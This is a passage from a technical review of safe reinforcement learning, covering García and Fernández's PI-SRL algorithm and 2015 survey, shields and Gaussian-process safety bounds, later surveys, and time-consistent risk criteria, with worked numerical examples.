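The three definitions classify different steps as unsafe. A rover that rolls gently into a crater may receive no bad reward and encounter only familiar ground, but it can't return. A turbine can hum hard enough to damage itself and still return to its starting fuel level. A helicopter hovering in calm air at a new altitude is in no danger, but García and Fernández's definition counts its state as risky.

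### The PI-SRL algorithm

García and Fernández use their definition in the algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning). It needs a teacher, such as a person or a hand-written controller, that performs the task safely but not very well.

In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher. Its memory, the case base, starts empty. Each case consists of a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value. At every step, the agent looks for the stored state nearest to the current one. If that state is within a distance θ, the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise, it takes the teacher's action and adds a new case. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states when the teacher performs the task. When the memory exceeds a fixed size, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

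Simply recording everything the teacher does works less well. After 100 helicopter episodes and 600,000 recorded cases, the agent's copy of the teacher still crashed continually. Each small difference from the teacher's action put the helicopter in a slightly different state, and these differences accumulated until it was far from any recorded state. PI-SRL instead uses the teacher's actions in those unfamiliar states, and its copy, limited to about 50,000 cases, flew without crashing.

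In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the teacher. It first estimates the value of each stored state by averaging the returns that follow it. It then repeats the following steps:

1. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, it follows the teacher until it is back in a known one.
3. After the episode, it discards what happened unless the total reward was within 5% of the best so far.
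4. From a good episode, it adds the unknown states to memory. In known states, it replaces the stored action with the noisy one if the temporal-difference error was positive.

The last step ignores negative errors, so it is an extreme form of the risk-seeking version of Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule. Although the agent explores cautiously, it learns optimistically from what it finds, so it can replace a good action with a worse one after a lucky outcome. Discarding poor episodes limits this.

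García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks:

- **Car parking.** The teacher drove the long way round an obstacle and earned 4.75 per trial. With little noise, the agent had no collisions but hardly improved. With more noise, it found a shorter route and earned about 6.1 per trial, but collided in 79 of 500 trials on average.
- **Pole balancing.** More noise again brought both higher rewards and more failures. In the high-noise runs, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000. As the agent learned to keep the pole upright and the cart centred, its known states moved away from the failure limits.
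- **Helicopter hovering.** The teacher scored about −78,000 per episode. With a medium amount of noise, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes without a single crash. With more noise it averaged about −15,000 with some crashes. The method that won a 2009 helicopter competition scored slightly better, at about −14,000, but crashed significantly more often.
- **Business management.** The agent set ten variables, such as prices and advertising, for a company competing with five others. Medium noise caused no bankruptcies. High noise earned more than either rival method and caused fewer bankruptcies.

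The helicopter result is the most encouraging, because the agent more than halved the teacher's losses without any damage. The parking task shows the limits of the approach, because the shorter route passes close to the obstacle and noise in a known state can cause a collision before the agent reaches an unknown one. García and Fernández accept that the second stage can't avoid all damage.

When the noise in the car's steering was tripled, the stored policy hit the wall continually, even though the agent added no noise of its own. The policy had been safe only under the conditions in which the agent learned it.

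Choosing σ can also cause damage. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is high. An engineer with a real helicopter would have to know a suitable σ beforehand or risk some crashes to find it.

### Asking for help sooner

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández criticize the step function in PI-SRL because the agent may call the teacher too late. An agent just inside the threshold θ acts alone, even if its next action will take it somewhere the teacher can't save it. In 2013, they and a colleague had introduced PR-SRL, which replaces the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of following the teacher.

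For example, a curve that reaches 1/2 at θ might give a 0.27 probability of advice at each step when the distance is 0.9θ. An agent that stayed there for five steps would have a 79% chance of receiving advice at least once. With the step function, it would receive none. With the sigmoid, the teacher has more time to act, but the agent also receives advice in some states where it could have managed alone.

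Other researchers had already used distance to decide when a robot should ask for help. In 1998, Getachew Hailu and Gerald Sommer built a learner that asked its teacher for help whenever a state was too far from those its network covered. Jeffery Clouse's 1997 learner instead asked for help when its estimates of the values of all the available actions were similar. This rule works badly in a maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so the estimates are similar almost everywhere. The similarity of the estimates also doesn't show whether a state is dangerous.

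Alternatively, the teacher can decide when to step in. The learner then doesn't need to measure its own uncertainty, but a person has to watch it constantly and recognize danger in time.

An agent can also explore without a teacher and steer away from actions with unpredictable results. In 2013, Clement Gehring and Doina Precup measured the controllability $C$ of each action with the rule

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

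where δ is the temporal-difference error and α′ a step size. $C$ settles at minus the average size of the error. The agent takes the action with the highest value of $Q + wC$, where the weight $w$ sets how much it values predictability.

Once the pump operator's values are correct, hard running has an error of +4 three times out of four and −12 otherwise, so its $C$ is −6. Gentle running has no error, so its $C$ is 0. Since $Q$ is 30 for hard running and 29 for gentle running, the operator switches to gentle running when $w$ is above 1/6. But the operator has to break some pumps to learn this. If $C$ starts at zero, an action that nobody has tried looks perfectly controllable. García and Fernández similarly criticize such methods for avoiding risk only after the agent has learned the risk values.

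### Confidence bounds and shields

More recent methods are meant to predict danger in states the agent hasn't visited. Many use a Gaussian process, which estimates a function from samples and gives a margin of error that widens with distance from the data.

The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), applies this to a measurable safety feature of each state. Suppose a rover can manage slopes of up to 20 degrees. If the model predicts a slope of 12 degrees with a margin of 5, the rover is allowed to go there, but not if the margin is 10. The rover must also be able to return to the states already classified as safe. It visits the state with the most uncertain slope among those that could extend the safe area. The starting area can be a single state, as long as the rover can safely stay there.

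A shield checks every action that the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones with actions from a trusted backup controller. Before allowing an action, the shield has to make sure that the backup controller can still take over afterwards. The GUARDIAN example in the previous section showed why checking only the next step isn't enough.

For example, the car needs 56 metres to brake from 30 metres per second. If it is 90 metres from the wall, the shield can let it continue at the same speed for another second, because it will still have 60 metres left. At 60 metres, another second would leave only 30, so the shield brakes. The agent can use any policy, even an untrained neural network, because the safety argument depends only on the brakes.

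Earlier shields often needed an exact model of the system. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learns the model during training instead. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, which is a region that the system never leaves under that controller. At step $t$, the shield allows the agent's action if the backup controller could afterwards return the system to this region within $N$ steps, without a violation on the way, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_t$. If the system starts in the region, then

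$$P(\text{no violation in } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t$$

To keep the chance of a violation in 1,000 steps to 1%, the risk at each step can be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Confirming such a small risk by simulation with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failure-free runs for every action. Goodall instead calculates the risk directly from the Gaussian process, and reports no violations in a set of control tasks.

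The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process is well calibrated, the real system is smooth, and disturbances stay within known bounds. The invariant set is also a strong assumption, because working out where a controller will keep a system requires a good model of the system, at least in that region.

Vignola and colleagues don't use a backup controller. They draw a number of possible models from a Gaussian process and choose a policy that meets the cost limit in all of them. If one of the sampled models is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe in reality. To have such a model with probability $1 - p$, they need at least

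$$M = \frac{\ln p}{\ln\big(1 - e^{-d(B^2/2 + \varphi)}\big)}$$

samples. Here $d$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is a bound on the error of the initial model, and φ increases with the required closeness. With $p = 0.05$ and both $B$ and φ equal to 1, a system with 4 state variables needs about 1,200 samples. One with 12, like the helicopter, needs about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

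In 2025, Yarden As and colleagues had published ActSafe, a related method that explores first and pursues reward only afterwards. Vignola and colleagues let the agent pursue reward from the start, as long as each policy also gathers enough information. They tested this in simulation and on real robots. Their guarantee covers every episode during learning, but it limits only the expected cost, so a rare episode can still have a high cost. The guarantee also requires a known value of $B$ and at least one policy that meets the limit under every model the designer considers possible.

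### Is a safe starting point too much to assume?

All the methods with a safety guarantee start from something already safe, which is arguably what safe learning was supposed to produce. The example of the robot with two switches shows that these methods need some prior knowledge. It is unclear whether people can supply this knowledge more easily than they can supply a good policy.

Hans and colleagues point out that existing plants usually have a basic controller. The one they wrote by hand for the turbine raises the fuel level when it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. It soon alternates between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45, with an average reward of 0.725. The agent found the optimal policy without causing any damage, and that policy's average reward is 61% higher. Writing the basic controller only required knowing how to keep the humming low, not how to get the most power out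 of the turbine.

The objection is stronger when nobody has a safe controller, or when nobody can check the other assumptions without risking damage. Methods based on distance or Gaussian processes usually assume that similar states behave similarly. This assumption can fail at the edge of a cliff, where moving one more centimetre can cause a fall. If a designer sets $B$ too low, the agent may treat a dangerous policy as safe, and the designer may discover the mistake only after an accident.

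Some researchers have tried to rely on less knowledge. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) proposes an approach that needs neither a safety function for the whole environment nor a particular form of dynamics. Schmoeller da Roza and Diepold's method (2024) needs only recorded data from a safe controller. Their agent learns several models from these data and uses them to correct each action before taking it. They report significantly fewer violations than with comparable methods, but not zero.

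## García and Fernández's survey of safe reinforcement learning

By 2013, researchers in operations research, control engineering and machine learning had all proposed definitions of risk or safety, but nobody had classified them. García and Fernández began this work soon after developing PI-SRL. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received their survey in December 2013 and published it in August 2015. Researchers still use it as a reference, and Vignola and colleagues cited it in 2026 along with two of the later surveys.

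### What counts as safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize the expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment (using the policy after training), or both.

Each "and/or" allows three readings, so the definition covers nine different requirements. The weakest is reasonable performance after training, which an agent would meet even if it crashed a helicopter for 3,000 episodes before flying well. The strictest is both reasonable performance and respect for constraints from the first step of training onwards, which the robot with two unlabelled switches could not guarantee.

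Taken literally, the rest of the definition excludes Heger's method, which the survey covers, because Heger's agent accepts a lower expected return to improve its worst return. The definition also includes ordinary Q-learning when it is used to fly a helicopter, since Q-learning maximizes expected return and safety matters in that problem.

A loose definition is useful for collecting a scattered literature, but under it an engineer learns very little from the label "safe" unless told which requirement the algorithm meets, and when.

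García and Fernández's definition lets safety constraints apply during learning, deployment or both. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) require the agent to maximize reward while satisfying safety constraints during both. Many of the methods they describe don't meet this standard. For example, an agent trained with a Lagrange method can exceed its cost limit many times before the multiplier that penalizes cost settles.

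### The two branches

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first changes the optimization criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. The second keeps the expected return as the criterion and changes how the agent explores.

| Branch | Group | What the method does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Worst case | Maximizes the return under the worst outcome or the worst model | Heger; Nilim and El Ghaoui |
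| Criterion | Risk-sensitive | Uses exponential utility, or subtracts a weighted measure of risk from the return | Howard and Matheson; Neuneier and Mihatsch; Geibel and Wysotzki |
| Criterion | Constrained | Maximizes expected return among policies that meet a condition | Tamar and colleagues; Moldovan and Abbeel |
| Criterion | Other | Uses measures from finance, or estimates the density of the return | Morimura and colleagues |
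| Exploration | Outside knowledge: initial knowledge | Starts the agent with a rough solution | The 2009 helicopter competition winner |
| Exploration | Outside knowledge: demonstrations | Computes a policy from recordings of a teacher | Learning from recorded helicopter flights |
| Exploration | Outside knowledge: advice | Lets a teacher step in during learning | PI-SRL; Hans and colleagues |
| Exploration | Risk measure | Steers exploration away from actions that seem risky | Gehring and Precup; Law |

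The branches roughly match the two periods in the definition. García and Fernández observe that most methods with a changed criterion aim for a safe policy at the end of training, while most in the exploration branch try to prevent damage during training.

José Antonio Martín H. and Javier Lope won the 2009 helicopter competition by evolving neural networks. Their starting population included copies of several teachers that flew without errors, and the algorithm made only slight changes to these copies. This initial knowledge shortens the period of random flying, but it doesn't protect the agent once it explores beyond what the teachers did.

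Pieter Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher's demonstration flights with a helicopter, learned a model of the helicopter from the recordings and computed a policy from the model. No helicopter can crash during the computation, and the resulting policy can fly better than the teacher. However, the recordings limit how good the policy can become, and they don't show what to do in states the teacher never entered.

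The learner can ask a teacher for advice, as in PI-SRL, or the teacher can decide when to give it. In a 2013 system by Pablo Quintía Vidal and colleagues, a person watches a robot and presses a joystick button to punish it for a mistake. The robot learns from the punishment and hands over control. The person then drives the robot to a suitable place and presses a second button to restart learning.

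Michael Rosenstein and Andrew Barto instead had the learner and the teacher share control. At each step, the system mixes the learner's exploratory action $a_E$ with the teacher's action $a_T$:

$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

The learner acts alone at $k = 1$, and the teacher acts alone at $k = 0$. But a mixture of two safe actions can be dangerous. If the teacher would steer a car 20 degrees to the left of a tree and the learner would steer it 20 degrees to the right, the mixture at $k = 1/2$ steers it straight into the tree.

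**Risk measures.** Gehring and Precup's agent prefers actions with small temporal-difference errors. Law's agent scores an action's risk partly by the entropy of its outcomes, which is high when the outcome is hard to predict. The score also includes the action's expected return, because an action that always ends in a fall has zero entropy.

García and Fernández acknowledge that researchers developed some of these methods for other purposes, such as faster learning, but include them because they also reduce the number of accidents.

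### Thirty methods and seventeen labels for risk

A table in the survey compares most of the methods by type of learning, problem size, form of risk and exploration strategy. Some of its 30 entries cover several papers by the same authors.

| | Model-free | Model-based | Policy search | Relational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed criterion | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Changed exploration | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
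| Total | 21 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, learn values directly from experience. Model-based methods first estimate how the environment behaves, and policy search adjusts the policy itself. Relational methods describe states and actions in terms of objects and the relations between them.

The two-to-one majority for exploration in the table doesn't show that researchers cared more about it, because the table omits methods that compute a policy from a known model, such as Howard and Matheson's, and has no entries from the "other" group of criteria. Teacher advice alone accounts for 11 of the 20 exploration entries.

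In García and Fernández's survey, only one of the ten methods that changed the optimality criterion had handled a problem in which both the states and the actions were continuous or very numerous, compared with eight of the twenty exploration methods. A designer working with a real robot in 2015 would therefore have found few risk-averse objectives tried on problems of that size.

García and Fernández also argue that safe reinforcement learning needs more model-based methods, because an agent with a model can predict what an action will do before taking it. The agent then needs a safe way to collect data for the model, they add. Later methods that use confidence bounds or shields, including Goodall's, take this approach. They learn a model and use it to decide where the agent may go.

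The column for risk contains seventeen different labels. Five methods have the label "initial exploration" and four have the label "human", meaning that a person decides what is risky. Heger's worst case, Gaskett's blend of best and worst actions and Borkar's exponential criterion share the label "Var", for variance. The column therefore mixes definitions of danger with ways of avoiding it and groups criteria that can disagree. For example, a guaranteed reward of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same worst outcome but different variances.

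García and Fernández conclude that the many forms of risk make it difficult to design a common benchmark, because methods with different safety objectives produce different policies. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem, for example, a controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 would get a perfect score on a benchmark that measured the variance or the worst case of the return, but would do badly on one that counted overflows.

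Researchers have since built common benchmarks, mostly by choosing one kind of danger in advance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym, and describes the benchmarks' reward and cost functions as tailored to particular tasks. Researchers can then compare methods by reward and cost. A method designed to reduce the variance of the return, or to avoid unfamiliar states, gets credit for doing so only if this also lowers the cost.

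### Five ways to combine an objective with a warning

García and Fernández help designers choose a method by asking whether the objective includes risk and what kind of danger the agent can detect. Immediate detection works from the first steps of learning but covers only the present situation. The agent can detect long-term dangers only after it has learned to estimate them.

| Objective | Danger detected | Example or proposal |
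|---|---|---|
| Includes risk | Long-term | Geibel and Wysotzki's estimate of the probability of an error |
| Includes risk | Immediate and long-term | Proposal: add a teacher who helps in unfamiliar states |
| Expected return | Immediate | PI-SRL |
| Expected return | Long-term | Gehring and Precup's controllability measure |
| Expected return | Immediate and long-term | Proposal: ask the teacher when a state is unfamiliar or its estimated risk is high |

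The table has no row that pairs an objective that includes risk with immediate detection alone, because an agent that optimizes long-term risk has to estimate it. García and Fernández describe both proposals as open research problems. Goodall's shield comes close to the last one, since it looks ahead for danger from the first step while the agent pursues ordinary reward.

García and Fernández see advantages in leaving the objective unchanged. They object that a risk-averse objective distorts the learned values, which then no longer give the true average return of the agent's actions. But the pump operator with κ = 0.1 solved this by keeping a second table of ordinary values. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent that learns about risk only by experiencing it has to enter dangerous states repeatedly before it can avoid them.

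A teacher can keep the pump operator from breaking pumps during training. But if the objective is still to maximize expected return, the operator will run the pump hard as soon as the teacher leaves, because running it hard gives a higher return on average. If breakdowns are unacceptable in themselves, the objective, a constraint or a permanent safeguard has to account for them.

### Unfamiliarity as a measure of risk

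García and Fernández want a measure of risk that works in any dangerous environment and doesn't depend on the task. They argue that variance and the worst outcome don't meet this standard, because in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world neither identifies which policies lead to the error states. They propose measuring risk more generally, by how little the agent knows about a state.

PI-SRL measures this by the distance to the nearest stored state. García and Fernández also mention using the number of times the agent has visited a state, the number of times it has substantially changed its estimates there, or the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values of the available actions.

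The version based on visits fails in the same grid world. Suppose an agent has learned by trial and error and has ended 400 runs on the same error square. If it measures unfamiliarity as one divided by the square root of the number of visits, the measure falls with each visit, from 1 after the first to 0.05 after the last. The agent now rates the square as one of the least risky in the grid, although entering it is an error every time.

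PI-SRL largely avoids this mistake because its memory starts with the teacher's states and later accepts new states only from episodes that went almost as well as the best so far. The safety therefore comes from the teacher, and a familiar state is one that the agent or its teacher has passed through successfully.

Past success doesn't prove safety either. Suppose a car regularly passes close to a parked lorry, with a 1% chance of a collision each time. The first 50 passes have a 61% chance of all avoiding a collision. If they do, the memory contains the same position many times, so the distance to the nearest stored state is almost zero and the risk function returns 0.

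The distance-based measure also turns out to depend on the task. If an engineer records a helicopter's altitude in centimetres instead of metres, differences in altitude contribute 100 times as much to the distance, and states that were familiar become unfamiliar. The gap between action values is unreliable too. García and Fernández criticize it for giving misleading results in mazes, but later include it in their list of general measures.

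One major advantage of unfamiliarity is that it can produce a warning before the first accident, while an estimate of the probability of an error requires data about errors or a model of the system. Unfamiliarity measures the agent's ignorance, which is a good reason to ask for help, but an agent can also be in danger in situations it knows well. This supports García and Fernández's proposal to call the teacher when either the unfamiliarity or the estimated risk is high.

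### Overlapping groups and inconsistent definitions

García and Fernández acknowledge that their two branches overlap, because an agent with a different criterion prefers different actions and so explores differently. They place constrained methods in the criterion branch, but accept that these could also go in the exploration branch because the agent still maximizes expected return. They also note that Gehring and Precup's method would belong with the constrained methods if controllability were a strict condition instead of a bonus.

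Other placements are harder to defend. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had a person reward a learner directly, and the learner tried to maximize this feedback instead of the environment's reward. This changes the objective, but García and Fernández discuss the work under teacher advice, in the branch for methods that keep the objective the same.

Geibel and Wysotzki set a limit on the probability of an error, but their algorithm solves this problem by maximizing a weighted sum of return and risk, and García and Fernández therefore list the paper under weighted sums. The survey classifies some papers by problem and others by algorithm, so two papers about the same kind of safety can end up in different groups.

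The survey also contains a sign error that could do real damage in an implementation. The general definition of the risk-sensitive criterion has a parameter β and states that β above 0 means risk aversion. The exponential criterion that follows is

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \max_\pi \Big\{\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)\Big\}$$

Here a positive β rewards variance, so risk aversion requires a negative β, as the text under the formula correctly explains. The confusion probably comes from the control literature, where $G$ is a cost that the controller minimizes and a positive β means risk aversion.

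A machine pays 100 with probability 0.96 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.04, for an average of 56. If an engineer reads only the general definition and sets β to 0.01, intending to make the agent cautious, the machine's value is 95.9, and the agent would choose it over a sure 90. With β = −0.01, the value is −678.

García and Fernández also write that all the exponential methods associate risk with variance. This is true only when the coefficient is small. For the same machine, the mean minus 0.005 times the variance is −176, far above the exact value of −678. The difference comes from the rare, severe loss, the kind of event they criticize variance for underestimating.

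García and Fernández define the return as the "expected cumulative future discounted reward" but write it as the random sum of discounted rewards. Their formulas make sense only if the return is the random sum. If it were an expectation, it would be a fixed number for each policy, so its variance would always be zero and every policy would satisfy a limit on the variance.

The ambiguity causes more trouble in one of their constraints:

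$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[G] \ge \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

An expected return is an average over possible runs, so it can be random only if something besides the run is uncertain. One of the papers García and Fernández cite for the formula, by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, deals with uncertain model parameters. Suppose the pump operator thinks that hard running breaks the pump with a probability of either 1/4 or 1/2, and considers both equally likely. The expected return is then either 30 or about 15.7, so it is at least 25 with probability 1/2. More data would show the operator which breakdown probability is right, but wouldn't prevent an unlucky series of breakdowns. A reader who thinks the formula is about individual runs would wrongly expect it to protect against such a series.

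García and Fernández also make a slip in describing work by Alborz Geramifard and colleagues, whose learner checks each action with a function called "safe". In their description, the function returns true when the action will end in catastrophe, rather than when it is safe.

### What the survey leaves out

García and Fernández mention CVaR in only one sentence, where they write that Morimura and colleagues' algorithm for it had proved effective only in a very simple problem with 14 states. They don't cite Artzner and colleagues on coherent measures, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula or Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 method for MDPs.

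This is a serious gap, because CVaR addresses two of their main complaints about variance. It doesn't penalize unusually good results, and it accounts for the size of rare losses. Timing partly explains the gap, since Tamar and colleagues published their policy gradient method for CVaR only in 2015. But the theory was available earlier, mostly in finance and operations research journals.

The survey also has no category for a reward that doesn't match what the designer wants. Suppose a pump operator's reward depends on how much water passes a meter, and the operator learns to send the same water around a loop. The return is equally high in every run, so every criterion based on the return, including its variance and its worst case, would rate this policy as successful and safe, although no water reaches the customers.

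A teacher watching the pump could step in, and Knox and Stone's learner would respond to the teacher's disapproval instead of the meter. The survey therefore includes methods that could help with this kind of problem, but it treats them as ways to guide exploration.

Later surveys discuss the problem more but do not make it central. Gu and colleagues collect five definitions of safety, one of which requires agents to act in accordance with human desires. They then model safe reinforcement learning as a constrained MDP, in which the designer has already supplied a reward and a cost. Kushwaha and colleagues describe work on specifying rewards as complementary to safe reinforcement learning and suggest combining learned rewards with safety constraints.

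### How later surveys redrew the map

Two surveys from 2021 extended the subject beyond reinforcement learning. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, point out that the 2015 survey didn't consider related work in optimization and active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to collect. These fields also study how to avoid irrecoverable losses. For example, a technician who tunes a machine by trial and error has no sequence of states to plan for, but one bad setting could still break the machine.

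*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) brings in control theory. It describes every problem with a model of the robot, a cost function for the task and a set of constraints, any of which may be partly unknown. A designer starts by asking what is known in advance and what the robot has to learn from data. This scheme does not use the two branches of García and Fernández's 2015 survey.

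Brunke and colleagues also rank guarantees by strength:

- **Level III:** the robot satisfies every constraint at every step.
- **Level II:** the robot satisfies each constraint at each step with at least a given probability.
- **Level I:** the method only encourages the robot to satisfy the constraints, for example through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost.

This ranking gives a designer more information than the 2015 categories, which don't indicate how strong a guarantee is. But a higher level doesn't always mean fewer violations. If a robot has a Level II guarantee of satisfying a constraint with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of its runs may still contain a violation. A Level I guarantee that limits the expected number of violations to 0.01 per run is stricter, because at most 1% of runs can then contain one.

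Gu and colleagues organize the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, what applications exist, which benchmarks are fair and what challenges remain. They divide algorithms mainly into model-based and model-free ones, a distinction that was just one column of a table in the 2015 survey. They also separate single-agent problems from multi-agent ones.

The largest change since 2015 is the wider use of constraints. Only four of the 30 entries in García and Fernández's table are constrained methods. By 2022, Gu and colleagues wrote that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning as a constrained MDP, and Kushwaha and colleagues call this the prevalent formalism. One practical reason, according to Wachi and colleagues, is that cost has the same mathematical structure as reward. A designer can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the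 reward and use an existing algorithm.

The meaning of the constrained group has changed as well. García and Fernández define a constraint as a limit on some function related to the return, and their typical example requires the expected return to stay above a threshold. This condition doesn't affect the choice of final policy, because if any policy meets the threshold, the one with the highest expected return does too. It matters only during learning, when it prevents the agent from trying policies much worse than one it already has. Later surveys instead base the constraint on a separate cost, which can record an overflow or a collision that doesn't affect the reward.

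Wachi and colleagues repeat García and Fernández's four groups of criteria, then keep only the constrained group and divide it into seven formulations. They also apply the phrase "learning and/or deployment" to individual algorithms, in a table that shows whether each is guaranteed to be safe during training, after training or both.

Whether a method guarantees safety during training depends heavily on the type of constraint. In García and Fernández's table, only one of 17 papers that limit the expected total cost while the agent learns by acting guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of eight that impose a fixed limit at every step. An agent with a good enough model can check a limit on the next step before it acts, whereas an expected total is an average over many runs.

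Not all work on safe reinforcement learning has kept to constraints. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which deals with systems that override an agent's unsafe actions, keeps the two branches of the 2015 survey but renames them "reward shaping" and "safe exploration". It adds adversarial training as a third approach and calls the new names more general. But "reward shaping" is narrower than the name it replaces, because it doesn't cover methods such as Heger's, in which the agent leaves the rewards as they are and changes only how it judges the possible returns.

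*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists robustness, safety constraints and exploration as three aspects of training, and says a designer will probably need all of them. This avoids having to decide which branch a method belongs to. For example, a delivery drone may need a policy that tolerates errors in its model of the wind, a limit on how often it flies over people, and a way to learn without crashing.

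García and Fernández's categories all assume a single learner, with or without a teacher. Kushwaha and colleagues' 2025 survey, revised in April 2026, adds safety among several agents, the subject of three of its five open problems. Two drones may each stay inside a permitted corridor and still collide where the corridors cross, so limiting each drone's own behaviour isn't enough.

Kushwaha and colleagues also summarize the 2015 survey, but with two changes. They add CVaR to its risk-sensitive criteria, citing a 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues that isn't in the survey's references, and they move Geibel and Wysotzki from the risk-sensitive group to the constrained group. Both changes improve the classification, but a reader who knows the survey only from this summary would wrongly think García and Fernández discussed CVaR.

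## Whether risk should be judged on the total or at every step

García and Fernández sort methods by how they measure risk, but a designer also has to decide when to measure it. An agent can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole run, or at every step, to the value of what may come next. The two approaches can give very different results even when the agent has no choices to make.

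Suppose a gambler flips two fair coins, one after the other, and each pays 0 or 1. The gambler judges gambles by CVaR at α = 1/2, the average over the worst half of outcomes. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The worst half contains 0 and 1 in equal parts, so the score is 0.5.

If the gambler judges step by step, the score is instead 0. After the first flip, the worst half of the second flip's outcomes pays 0, so the second coin adds nothing and the gamble is worth whatever the first coin paid. Before the first flip, the worst half of that amount's possible values is also 0.

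With 100 flips, the score on the total is 46, but the step-by-step score is still 0. A gambler who judges risk at every step would therefore take a sure payment of 1 over the flips, even though the chance of the flips paying 1 or less in total is about 1 in $10^{28}$.

Judging risk at every step isn't always more pessimistic than judging it on the total. Suppose a coin flip decides between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the score is the average over the worst half of outcomes. On the total, the score is −3.7. Step by step, the gamble scores −2, which is better than −3, so the worst half of the coin flip is the sure loss. The score is then −3, and the possible loss of 10 doesn't affect it.

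### Time consistency

The gambler who judges the total, by contrast, makes a plan and then abandons it. Before the first flip, two coins score 0.5, while one coin plus a sure 0.2 would score only 0.2, so the gambler plans to keep the second coin. After the first flip, the second coin scores 0 on its own, so the gambler will sell it for 0.2, whichever way the first coin landed.

A time-consistent criterion rules out such reversals. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define the property in terms of plans: if the decision maker solves the problem again at a later stage, after seeing some outcomes, the original plan must still be optimal. Other authors define it in terms of values. If $\rho_t(X)$ is the value of a gamble $X$ given what the decision maker knows at time $t$, the condition is

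$$\rho_t(X) = \rho_t\big(\rho_{t+1}(X)\big)$$

Replacing a gamble with the value it will have tomorrow must not change its value today. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that this requirement is equivalent to a rule about rankings: if $X$ will be worth at least as much as $Y$ tomorrow in every case, then $X$ must be worth at least as much as $Y$ today. The gambler breaks this rule because selling the second coin looks better tomorrow in both cases but worse today.

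Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the principle behind time consistency "rather vague" because it does not specify which criterion the decision maker should use when solving the problem again. Jaquette's example shows how much that choice matters.

### Jaquette's repeated gamble

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example from *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*. A decision maker chooses between two gambles every second step, forever. The discount factor is 1/2 per step, so each round counts a quarter as much as the one before. Valued at the moment of choice, the first gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The averages are 2 and 1.4.

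A risk-neutral decision maker always takes the first gamble, for an expected return of 2.67. A decision maker who applies the exponential criterion at every step, with θ = 1, always takes the second. Under this criterion, that policy has a value of 1.40, compared with 0.46 for always taking the first.

When the same criterion applies once, to the total, the certain equivalents of the independent rounds add up:

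$$CE(G) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} -\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-X_n/4^n}\big]$$

Here $X_n$ is the payment from round $n$, counting from zero. The table shows what each round contributes.

| Round | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 1.103 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.085 |
| All later rounds | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Total | 1.213 | 1.532 |

The best plan is to take the second gamble once and the first gamble in every round after that, which scores 1.64. By round 2, the first gamble's prize of 4 is worth only 1 when valued from the start, and with amounts this small, its higher average outweighs its risk.

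In round 2, however, the decision maker faces the same problem as at the start. Solving it again with θ = 1 leads to taking the second gamble again, and the same happens in every later round. Someone who keeps replanning therefore ends up with 1.53 instead of 1.64.

The cause is a change of units. One unit of money in round 2 is worth a quarter of a unit at the start, so an aversion of 1 per unit at the start becomes 1/4 per unit in round 2. With θ = 1/4, the decision maker would keep to the plan. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that the exponential criterion is time consistent if θ stays constant, but the replanner in effect quadruples θ every round.

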